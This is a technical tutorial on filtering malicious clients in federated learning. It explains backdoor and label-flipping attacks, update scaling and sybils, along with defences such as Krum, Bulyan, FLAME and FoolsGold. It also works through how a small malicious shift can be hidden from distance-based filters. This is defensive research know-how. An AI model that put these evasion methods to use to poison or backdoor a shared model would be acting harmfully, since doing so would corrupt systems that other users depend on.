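# Choosing update representations that separate malicious from honest federated clients

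## What does the server receive, and what must it tell apart?

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server sends the current model to clients such as phones, hospitals or network sensors. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result, and the server combines the results into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method for phones, where the most useful training data (typed messages, photographs) is often too private to upload.

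Because of this privacy, the server cannot check what data a client used or whether the client followed the training instructions. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore send back results designed to corrupt the model, which is called poisoning. Filtering defences try to detect suspicious contributions and exclude them. The designer of a filter must first choose which numbers to compute from each contribution and compare, and that choice largely determines which attackers the filter can catch.

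### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each of them the same global model $G_t$. Client $i$ splits its data into small batches, adjusts the model slightly after each batch to reduce its errors, and goes through the data one or more times. It ends with a local model $W_i$ and returns it. The update is the difference between what the client returns and what it started from:

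$$\Delta_i = W_i - G_t$$

With $N$ clients in the round and equal weights, the server then computes

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of training examples. Work on attacks often uses equal weights instead because, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, point out, a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

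The shared starting point matters for averaging. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, but when the two shared a starting point, the average performed better than either classifier alone. A shared starting point also makes it reasonable to compare two updates parameter by parameter.

An update has one number for every parameter of the model. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) tests models including a LeNet (a small network for recognising handwritten characters) with about 66,000 parameters, a light version of the image classifier ResNet-18 with about 2.7 million, and an LSTM (a recurrent network, here for predicting the next word) with about 20 million. At four bytes a number, the LSTM's update is about 80 megabytes. A typical word-prediction experiment has 100 clients in a round,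 so the server holds 100 points in a space of 20 million dimensions. The distances between random points in such a space tend to differ little relative to their size, which is one reason comparing whole updates works badly.

### Honest clients differ from one another

The senders fall into three groups: honest clients with ordinary data, honest clients with unusual data, and malicious clients. A filter should keep both honest groups, and most of the difficulty comes from the one with unusual data.

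Client datasets are non-IID when they come from different distributions, as they nearly always do in practice. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. An honest client with only threes and eights will return an update that pushes the model strongly towards predicting those two digits. That update may well lie further from the average than a carefully made malicious one.

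*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes honest clients as forming groups with similar data. People who write about the same topic send similar updates to a word-prediction model, and a person with a very unusual vocabulary forms a group of one. A rule that rejects rare updates will always reject this honest client.

Experimenters usually simulate these differences. Fereidooni and colleagues use an "iid rate". At a rate of 0.7, a client draws 70% of its examples from the whole dataset and the rest from a single label, and at 0 it has only that label. Dao and colleagues draw each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 (lower values give more lopsided mixes), and they also use text and handwriting data that divide naturally by author. These settings matter when comparing results, because honest clients barely differ at an iid rate of 0.9,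 and a filter tested only there may not work when they differ more.

Clients can differ in how they label the same input, as well as in their label mix. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives judging sentiment and choosing a next word as examples. An honest client with its own labelling habits can therefore send exactly the update that an attacker would produce by changing labels, and no filter that uses only the update can tell them apart.

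### What attackers want, and what they control

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Fereidooni and colleagues tested such attacks with 49% of clients malicious and no defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an optimised attack cut accuracy from 77.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

A backdoor attack makes the model give an output of the attacker's choice on certain trigger inputs, without changing its ordinary behaviour. The trigger may be a pixel pattern the attacker adds to an image, or something that occurs naturally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained models to classify cars with certain features as birds, and to complete certain sentences with the attacker's word. In an example that recurs in later work, the model suggests "delicious" after "pasta from astoria tastes".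 The attacker wants people to keep using the model, so accuracy on all other inputs should stay high, and a drop in accuracy will not reveal the attack.

Label flipping means training on examples with changed labels, usually from one source class to one target class, such as sevens labeled as ones. It badly harms performance on that source class and needs no trigger. However, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is not sharp. Fereidooni and colleagues change labels at random and count the result as untargeted, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a continuum between targeted and untargeted goals.

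Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the client's software trains on it as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the whole client and can choose every number in the update. Model poisoning is far more powerful. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, compared with 400 when they could poison only the data.

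Much of that power comes from scaling. Averaging divides each update by $N$, so an attacker with $N_A$ clients can multiply their updates by up to $N/N_A$ to undo the dilution. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 the factor is 5, and if they all send the same change, the average contains that change at full strength. The usual answer is clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit $S$ by multiplying it by

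$$\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right)$$

Rieger and colleagues set $S$ to the median length of all updates in the round, which stays within the range of honest updates' lengths as long as honest clients are the majority. Clipping removes the benefit of scaling an update but doesn't change its direction. Clipping alone can be a weak defense. In their tests on a network-intrusion detector, it reduced the simplest backdoor's success rate from 100% to 87.5%.

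*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that make small, optimised changes to an update so that it passes common defences. A filter that only looks for large updates would miss these attacks.

### From an update to a decision

The filters discussed here work in four steps. They compute a representation of each update (a vector of features), measure the distances between representations, group clients whose representations are close together, and decide which groups to reject. FreqFed, for example, turns the model's weights into frequency coefficients and keeps only the largest group.

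Two standard tools, HDBSCAN and principal component analysis, appear repeatedly. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups densely packed points and marks isolated points as outliers. It determines the number of groups itself, which suits a server that does not know how many kinds of client there are. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and replaces each vector with its coordinates along the first few. It can reduce millions of numbers to two or three, but the largest variation may come from differences between honest clients, in which case discarding the other directions removes the trace of an attack.

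The choice of representation limits every later step. If two updates have the same representation, any rule that works from representations must treat them alike, however good the clustering. For example, a filter that records only an update's direction cannot detect scaling, because multiplying an update by 5 leaves its direction unchanged. Similarly, a filter that reads only the output layer has no access to changes made in earlier layers. McMahan and colleagues use a general version of this principle, the data processing inequality, to argue that an update never contains more information than the data behind it. By the same principle, a representation never contains more information than the update it is computed from.

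A filter that keeps the whole update can miss a small malicious signal, because most of the numbers may reflect the client's ordinary data and the randomness of training. A good representation drops most of what varies among honest clients and keeps something that the attack needs in order to work. The candidates differ mainly because their designers made different guesses about what the attack needs.

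### What filters assume

Most of these defences take three things for granted.

- **Malicious clients are in the minority.** Rieger and colleagues and Fereidooni and colleagues both assume that they make up less than half. The decision step depends on this: a rule that keeps the largest cluster will keep the attackers once they form it.

- **The server has no data of its own.** It therefore cannot simply test each returned model on clean examples. Dao and colleagues call defences that need such data unrealistic, since they contradict the privacy guarantee that motivates federated learning.

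- **The server can read each update separately.** Without this there is nothing to represent.

The last assumption conflicts with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal to the server only the sum of the updates. In the simplest version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 4 and 7 and agree on the mask 9, they send 13 and −2. The server learns that the total is 11, but neither message reveals the client's value. The real protocol works with remainders, so that the masked values look uniformly random.

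Hiding the updates protects users' privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that in common word-prediction models, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so a single update can reveal which words a person used. Filters rely on similar leaks. DeepSight, for instance, estimates the mix of labels in a client's training data from its update. A protocol that prevents these leaks therefore also removes the information the filter needs.

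*BaFFLe* (2020) accepts this and checks the global model for backdoors instead, arguing that nobody can stop malicious clients from submitting poisoned updates without inspecting each update. In *SAFELearning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) seek a compromise by dividing clients into random subgroups and letting the server examine each subgroup's total. Any representation then describes several clients at once, and the honest members probably dilute the malicious signal. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still describes a tension between stronger privacy and the visibility that filtering needs. Results for filters that read individual updates therefore apply to deployments without standard secure aggregation.

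### How to score a filter

Two measures describe the strength of an attack. The poisoned-model rate (PMR) is the fraction of participating clients that are malicious. The poisoned-data rate (PDR) is the fraction of a malicious client's training data that is attack data. A higher PDR strengthens the backdoor but also makes the client's update easier to spot.

Two more measures describe the resulting model. Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output, and main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly. A successful defence lowers backdoor accuracy to its level without an attack, which may be above zero. In one of Fereidooni and colleagues' tests, it was 9.9% with no attacker because the attack's target label was "ship" and about a tenth of the test images were ships.

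The filter's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious clients that it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it rejects. Its precision is the share of rejected clients that are malicious. Dao and colleagues report false positives only for rounds without an attacker, where every rejection is a mistake. Such rounds are common. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each round draws 10 clients at random, about a third of rounds contain no malicious client.

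Backdoor accuracy alone is a poor score for a filter because it doesn't measure how many honest clients the filter rejects. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and 20 are malicious, a PMR of 20%. A filter rejects all 20 malicious clients and 30 honest ones. No poisoned update enters the average, so backdoor accuracy can be zero, and the true positive rate is 100%. But the false positive rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, and precision is 20/50, or 40%. If the 30 honest clients are the ones with unusual data, the model will learn little from them and may serve them badly.

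Something close to this happened in a word-prediction test by Rieger and colleagues. An earlier filter, FLGuard, cut backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0, but only 20.4% of the models it rejected were poisoned. With 10 malicious clients among 100, that implies roughly 49 rejected models, about 39 of them honest. Main-task accuracy fell only from 22.6% to 21.7%, so someone who saw only the two accuracy figures would hardly have noticed that the filter was rejecting more than 40% of the honest clients.

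## Why do distances between whole updates blur the attackers?

The simplest representation is the update itself. The server treats its $d$ numbers as the coordinates of a point and measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two clients:

$$\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d}(\Delta_{i,k}-\Delta_{j,k})^2}$$

Comparing whole updates has advantages. The server doesn't need to know the model's architecture, so the same code works for an image classifier and a word-prediction model. The comparison also uses every coordinate, so an attacker can't hide in a layer that the filter ignores. Crude attacks stand out too. Suppose each update has a million coordinates, and each coordinate varies randomly between honest clients with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 apart. An update multiplied by 5 is at least about 5,100 from each honest one,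 and an update of pure noise with a standard deviation of 3 is at least 3,160 away.

The trouble starts with attackers who make a smaller and more deliberate change.

### How Krum uses these distances

The standard example of a rule based on raw distances is Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for servers that combine gradients from many machines. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for a participant that may send anything.) They first proved that no weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one malicious client. If the server averages $N$ updates, an attacker who knows the others can send $N$ times the result it wants, minus the sum of the other updates, and the average will equal that result.

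A natural fix is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one malicious client but fails against two. Suppose seven clients each send one number. The five honest ones send 0, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the two malicious ones send 104 and 20. The 104 pulls the average of all seven up to 20, which is exactly what the other malicious client sent. The rule picks that 20 because the average of a set of points always has the smallest sum of squared distances to them.

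Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client, keep only the $N-f-2$ smallest of these distances, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects.
3. Add them up to get the client's score.
4. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

In the example, $f$ is 2, so each client's score covers its three nearest neighbours. The client that sent 2 has the lowest score, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while the client that sent 20 scores 714. The client at 104 no longer influences anyone else's score. Krum requires $2f+2<N$, so with 100 clients it can allow for up to 48 malicious clients. If the server expects 20, each score is the sum of 78 distances.

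Using one client's update and throwing away 99 is wasteful. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores and filters out the rest. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum because it performs better, though nobody had proved it robust before that paper.

Krum's own guarantee shows how the size of the model enters. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, with mean $g$ (the true gradient) and standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. They proved that Krum's choice points, on average, in a useful direction if

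$$\eta(N,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,s<\lVert g\rVert$$

where $\eta$ depends only on the numbers of clients. For 100 clients and $f=20$, their formula gives $\eta\approx36$. With a million coordinates and $s=1$, the true gradient would need a length above 36,000, whereas the random part of a typical honest update has a length of 1,000. The condition must also fail late in training, when the gradient shrinks and the noise remains. Krum may still work when it fails, but the proof no longer promises anything.

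*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a later guarantee, for a slightly altered Krum, that drops the assumption about how honest updates arise. It bounds the squared error by $6\left(1+\frac{f}{N-2f}\right)$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean. For 100 clients and $f=20$, that multiple is 8, so in the million-coordinate example Krum's output can lie as far as 2,828 from the honest mean under this bound. This is a worst case, but it shows that an attacker can shift the output further when honest updates are more spread out, whatever causes that spread.

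### A shift of 30 in a million coordinates

A short derivation shows how much a deliberate change can hide. Model each honest update as a common mean plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. In any one coordinate, the difference between two honest clients has variance $2s^2$, and the square of that difference has mean $2s^2$ and variance $8s^4$. Summing over all coordinates, the squared distance between two honest clients has

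$$\text{mean}=2ds^2,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=2s^2\sqrt{2d}$$

Now give a malicious client the same kind of noise plus a fixed shift of length $D$. The noise is as likely to point against the shift as along it, so on average the shift adds just $D^2$ to the squared distance. In units of the honest standard deviation, the malicious client stands out by

$$\frac{D^2}{2s^2\sqrt{2d}}$$

With $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $s=1$ and $D=30$, the squared distance between honest clients averages 2,000,000 with a standard deviation of 2,828, and the shift adds only 900. Honest clients are therefore about 1,414.2 apart, give or take 1, while the malicious client is about 1,414.5 from them. The shift adds so little because noise in a million dimensions is almost perpendicular to it, and a right triangle with legs of 1,414.2 and 30 has a hypotenuse of only about 1,414.5.

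The attacker would have to triple the shift, to about 92, before it stood out by three standard deviations. Averaging a client's distances to many others only halves the standard deviation, because every one of those distances contains the client's own noise. The shift of 30 is then still only about 0.6 standard deviations.

Attackers are easier to distinguish if the server knows which coordinates contain the shift. Suppose the whole shift lies in 1,000 of the million coordinates, moving each by a little under 1, and the server compares only those.

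| Coordinates compared | Mean squared distance between honest clients | Standard deviation | Added by the shift | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,828 | 900 | 0.3 |
| The 1,000 that hold the shift | 2,000 | 89 | 900 | 10 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 2,000 | 89 | about 0.9 | 0.01 |

The same malicious client goes from invisible to obvious, and the attacker has changed nothing. However, the last row is a warning. A random choice of 1,000 coordinates catches, on average, one of those that matter, and the filter ends up worse off than with the whole update. Having fewer dimensions doesn't help by itself. If a representation keeps $k$ of the $d$ coordinates and a fraction $q$ of the squared shift, it multiplies the malicious client's visibility by

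$$q\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

Keeping 1,000 coordinates out of a million therefore helps when they hold more than about 3% of the squared shift. That threshold is low, so a decent guess about which coordinates an attack shifts most may be enough.

### What the theorems on distance concentration prove

Papers on poisoning often explain the weakness of whole-update distances by saying that distances lose their meaning in high dimensions. The claim goes back to research on databases, where people search for the stored item most similar to a query. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition under which the nearest and the farthest point end up at practically the same distance. Let $R$ be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let $p$ be any positive constant. If

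$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R^p)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[R^p]\right)^2}\to 0$$

as the number of dimensions grows, then for any small $\varepsilon$, the probability that the farthest point lies within $1+\varepsilon$ times the distance of the nearest one tends to 1. The theorem holds for a fixed number of independently drawn points and a query chosen independently of them.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution meet the condition. In the model above, the relative variance of the squared distance is $2/d$, or two in a million. Beyer and colleagues showed that several less regular cases also meet it, including one in which all coordinates are correlated with one another and one in which each new coordinate varies less than the last. The effect also appears in far fewer dimensions. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was around ten million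 times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

But some data never meet the condition. If all coordinates are copies of one another, the points lie on a line however many coordinates there are. Beyer and colleagues also simulated points whose coordinates were all mixtures of the same two random numbers, and these behaved like points in a plane even with 100 coordinates. Tight clusters are another exception, because a query inside a cluster is clearly closer to its neighbours there than to everything else. This is the situation a clustering filter is designed for.

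Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied how fast contrast fades as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. They drew coordinates independently from a single distribution and measured each point's distance from the origin. The relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest, falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The gap itself stays bounded for Euclidean distance but grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of their squares. In their trials with ten random points in 100 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave the better relative contrast 98.2% of the time, and they recommended it for high-dimensional data.

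Under the noise model, switching to Manhattan distance would not help a filter. If the shift of 30 spreads evenly over all million coordinates, it moves the Manhattan distance between clients by about 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for Euclidean distance. If the shift is all in one coordinate, the figure for Manhattan distance drops to about 0.03. Aggarwal and colleagues measured contrast among points from the same distribution. A metric can improve that contrast without improving the contrast between malicious and honest clients, which is what a filter needs.

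Concentration doesn't in itself hurt detection. Honest distances in the model all fall within a few units of 1,414, so a small departure is easy to notice. A malicious client whose noise was 1% stronger than everyone else's would lie about 1,421 from the honest clients, seven standard deviations above the typical honest distance. Whole-update distance therefore measures the total amount of noise very precisely, but it hardly responds to a fixed shift, because the shift adds only its squared length to an enormous sum.

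### Real updates have fewer effective dimensions

The noise model exaggerates one thing, which is that the coordinates of a real update do not vary independently. An honest client whose images are mostly threes and eights moves thousands of weights together, and another client with the same mix moves them in much the same way. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of honest updates (the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together) and the variation is roughly normal, the squared distance between two honest clients has mean $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and variance $8\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance. The relative variance is then $2/d_{\text{eff}}$, where

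$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

This is the effective dimension. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and independently, and falls to 1 when all the variation lies along one line. Distances between real updates concentrate as much as distances between points with $d_{\text{eff}}$ independent coordinates, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ can be far smaller than the number of model parameters.

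In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of the 1999 theorem: if the relative variance does not shrink to zero, then, given enough sample points, the distances do not all become equal. They applied it to data in which a few hidden factors drive many coordinates and each coordinate also has its own noise. Distances keep their contrast as long as the factors' combined contribution grows at least as fast as the number of coordinates. Adding coordinates that contain only noise destroys that contrast. For client updates, the hidden factors would be things like label mix or writing topic, and the noise would come from the random order of training batches.

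*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition for Krum's guarantee in the same form, using the total variance of honest gradients without the number of coordinates. A large model whose honest updates vary little can therefore be easier to protect than a small one whose honest updates vary a lot.

A low effective dimension restores contrast between distances, but it makes a malicious shift of a given size harder to detect because the added contrast comes from variation among honest clients. In the earlier example with a million coordinates and a total variance of 1,000,000, the effective dimension drops to about 400 if 100 directions carry half the variance. Honest clients still lie about 1,414 apart on average, but the standard deviation of that distance is now 50 instead of 1. The shift of 30 then changes the distance by less than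 a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Identifying and removing those 100 directions would help, whereas principal component analysis normally keeps them. If the shift lies outside them, removing them makes it about a hundred times more visible, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations. That is still too little to detect one client, because the other 999,900 directions also contribute noise.

A server can estimate the effective dimension of its clients' updates from the squared distances between all pairs of updates, which Krum already computes. It squares the mean of these squared distances, doubles the result, and divides by their variance. If they have a standard deviation equal to 7% of their mean, the effective dimension is about 400. The estimate assumes that all honest updates come from one distribution. Clients that train for longer tend to send longer updates, which widens the range of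 distances and makes the effective dimension look lower than it is. Malicious updates in the round distort the estimate too.

### Three problems under one name

The term "curse of dimensionality" has never been precise. Beyer and colleagues complained that people used it vaguely to mean that high dimensions cause some kind of trouble. In work on poisoning, it covers at least three problems, which need different remedies.

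The derivation above describes the problem of accumulated noise. Every coordinate adds a little randomness to the distance, including the many that the attack never touches. Clients can reduce this noise by training on larger batches, because averaging a gradient over a batch divides the noise by the square root of the batch size, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. But the server can't make them collect more data. A lower-dimensional representation solves the noise problem if it keeps enough of the malicious change.

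*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) argues that honest and malicious updates have similar lengths and angles when a server compares them whole, because much of each update is irrelevant to the attack. The early layers of a network extract general features, such as edges in an image, that serve every class, and most parameters of a deep network are redundant. A label-flipping attack acts most directly on the output neurons of the source and target classes. In the paper's ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, those two neurons hold only about 1,000 of them, so detecting the attack from whole updates is, if anything, harder than in the million-coordinate example.

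A separate problem is that the malicious change may occupy only a few coordinates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, observed that a distance cannot distinguish two vectors that disagree slightly everywhere from two that disagree greatly in one place. A difference of 1 in each of a million coordinates gives a Euclidean distance of 1,000, and so does a difference of 1,000 in a single coordinate. Since honest clients routinely differ a little in each of the $d$ coordinates, a rule based on Euclidean distance has to tolerate a difference on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ in a single coordinate. This ambiguity comes from adding up the squares, so it would remain even if the attacker's own update had no noise. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), among other papers, attributes this $\sqrt{d}$ margin to the "so called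 curse of dimensionality", but the margin is a different effect from all distances becoming equal.

One remedy is to check coordinates individually. El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, which first selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then, in each coordinate, averages only the values closest to the median. It needs at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so with 100 clients it can tolerate 24. Bulyan removes a shift of 30 in a single coordinate, because two honest clients rarely differ by more than about 7 in any of a million coordinates. But if the attacker spreads the same shift over 1,000 coordinates, each moves by less than one standard deviation and looks ordinary. To catch that, the server must know which group of coordinates to add up the evidence over.

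An obvious option is to compare updates layer by layer. In *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, Yang, Gu and He blame the failure of existing defences on high dimensionality and on differences between clients' data. In discussing dimensionality, they describe attackers who alter only some parameters, such as those that honest clients rarely update. Their defence, FedDet, splits each update into layers and rescales every client's layer to the median length for that layer before averaging. Splitting helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. If the shift of 30 lies in a layer with 100,000 coordinates, comparing that layer alone raises the shift's visibility from 0.3 to 1 standard deviation, far below the 10 possible if the altered coordinates were known exactly. FedDet doesn't need the shift to be that visible, because it limits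 every client's influence on each layer and excludes nobody.

The hardest problem is that honest clients differ from one another. *Cronus* (2019) describes Krum as assuming that honest updates follow a normal distribution and lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues' proof does not need a normal distribution, but it needs every honest client to draw from the same distribution, which is not the case with non-IID data. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer blame this assumption for Multi-Krum's poor results on such data, where it rejects honest clients and admits malicious ones.

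Suppose a minority of honest clients have unusual data, and their updates differ from the majority's by a vector of length 200. In the million-coordinate example, this adds 40,000 to the squared distance, or 14 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for the attacker. A filter on whole updates will flag the honest minority with near certainty and miss the attacker. Larger batches make both groups stand out more, but the honest clients' contribution to the squared distance is still 44 times the attacker's. Measuring the angle between updates instead of the distance doesn't help either if the unusual data also change the update's direction.

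A lower-dimensional representation can help with this only when the honest differences and the attack fall in different places. If none of the honest minority's difference falls in the 1,000 coordinates that hold the whole malicious shift, then within those coordinates the attacker stands out by 10 standard deviations and the minority looks like ordinary clients. If 1% of the difference's squared length falls there, the minority stands out by 4.5 standard deviations, and a strict filter will start rejecting it. At 2.25%, the minority is exactly as far from the majority as the attacker is.

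## What does cosine distance gain, and what does it lose?

A malicious client that controls its whole update can choose the update's length freely. Many filters therefore ignore length and compare only directions, usually with cosine distance:

$$c_{ij}=1-\cos\theta_{ij}=1-\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

The dot product $\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine distance is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for two that point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by a positive number $a$ changes nothing, because $a$ cancels:

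$$\frac{(a\Delta_i)\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert a\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}=\frac{a\,(\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j)}{a\,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}=\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Cosine distance is closely related to Euclidean distance. For two updates of the same length $r$,

$$\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2=r^2+r^2-2\,\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j=2r^2(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$$

If the server first scales all updates to the same length, cosine and Euclidean distance rank every pair of clients identically. Any advantage of cosine distance therefore comes from ignoring length. Cosine distance still suffers from distance concentration, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular to one another.

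The result also depends on the point from which the server measures the angle. Some filters compare whole local models, $W_i=G_t+\Delta_i$, which makes an update's length matter again. Suppose the global model is (100, 0) and three clients send the updates (0, 1), (0, 5) and (0, −1). The cosine distance from the first update is 0 to the second and 2 to the third. Between whole models, those distances are about 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the client with the opposite update looks closer than the client whose update has the same direction but five times the length. When the global model is much longer than the updates, cosine distance between whole models behaves much like squared Euclidean distance.

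### Three cosines in a million dimensions

Suppose updates to the million-coordinate model again have independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, but all honest updates now also contain the same vector of length 200, which improves the model. Malicious updates contain it too, because the attacker wants ordinary accuracy to stay high. They also share a second vector of length 200 at right angles to the first.

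The noise contributes 1,000,000 to each squared length and each vector contributes 40,000, so honest updates have a squared length of about 1,040,000 and malicious ones about 1,080,000. On average, only the vectors that two clients share contribute to their dot product. The expected cosines are

$$\frac{40{,}000}{1{,}040{,}000}\approx0.0385,\qquad \frac{40{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}040{,}000\times1{,}080{,}000}}\approx0.0377,\qquad \frac{80{,}000}{1{,}080{,}000}\approx0.0741$$

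for two honest clients, for an honest and a malicious one, and for two malicious ones. Noise makes each cosine vary by about 0.001.

| Pair | Expected cosine | Compared with an honest pair | Expected squared distance | Compared with an honest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 0.0385 | | 2,000,000 | |
| One honest, one malicious | 0.0377 | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 2,040,000 | 14 standard deviations higher |
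| Two malicious clients | 0.0741 | 36 standard deviations higher | 2,000,000 | no difference |

Cosine distance barely separates the attackers from the honest clients, but it shows that the attackers are unusually similar to each other. Raw Euclidean distance clearly separates each attacker from the honest clients but misses this similarity. Subtracting one malicious update from another cancels the vector they share, so the distance between them looks like the distance between two honest clients.

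But the attacker can easily remove that second signal, because it comes from length. Malicious updates are about 1,039 long and honest ones about 1,020, with a standard deviation below 1. If the attacker multiplies each malicious update by 0.98, its squared distance from honest clients drops to about 1,998,800, which is within half a standard deviation of the usual 2,000,000. This scaling doesn't change the cosines, so the malicious clients would still resemble each other unless they sent different updates.

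### Rejecting clients far from the majority

One use of cosine distance is finding outliers. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) use HDBSCAN to group clients by the cosine distance between their whole local models, and remove those that deviate from the majority's direction. They then clip the remaining models and add random noise, because they expect some backdoored models to pass the filter.

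This kind of rule works best when honest clients' updates point in similar directions and a minority of attackers' updates point elsewhere. It fails when an honest minority has unusual data, or when the backdoor changes an update's direction as little as in the example above. Clustering may still catch the attackers in the second case, because 20 attackers with similar updates can form their own cluster, which a filter that keeps only the largest cluster will reject.

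*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, suggests that FLAME's effectiveness depends on how clients' data differ, although *FLAME* claims to need no strong assumptions about this. On traffic-sign images, FLAME held the success rate of IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, below 10% when every client had similar data, but no longer stopped the attack when the data were non-IID. Multi-Krum was one of the two defences that deteriorated most overall, which *BackDFL* attributes to reliance on similarity between clients.

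### Down-weighting clients that are too similar

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold, described in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, to defend against an attacker who joins under many accounts, called sybils. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit. When one extra client joined with ones labelled as sevens, the model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens. With two such clients, the figure rose to 96.2% because they outnumbered the only honest client that had ones.

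An attacker who can open accounts at will can also become the majority. FoolsGold therefore sets no limit on the number of attackers and requires only that at least one honest client has data for each class. It assumes that honest clients, whose data differ, will send more varied updates than sybils with a common goal. The server computes a weight for each client as follows:

1. Add up all the updates the client has sent so far. Call the sum its history.
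2. Compute the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between every pair of histories. For deep networks, use only the output layer, and optionally give more weight to the parameters there that are largest in the global model.
3. Find each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$.
4. Where $v_j>v_i$, multiply $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
5. Set $\alpha_i=1-\max_j cs_{ij}$, then divide every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, so that at least one client has the value 1.
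6. Replace $\alpha_i$ by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and multiply the client's update by the result.

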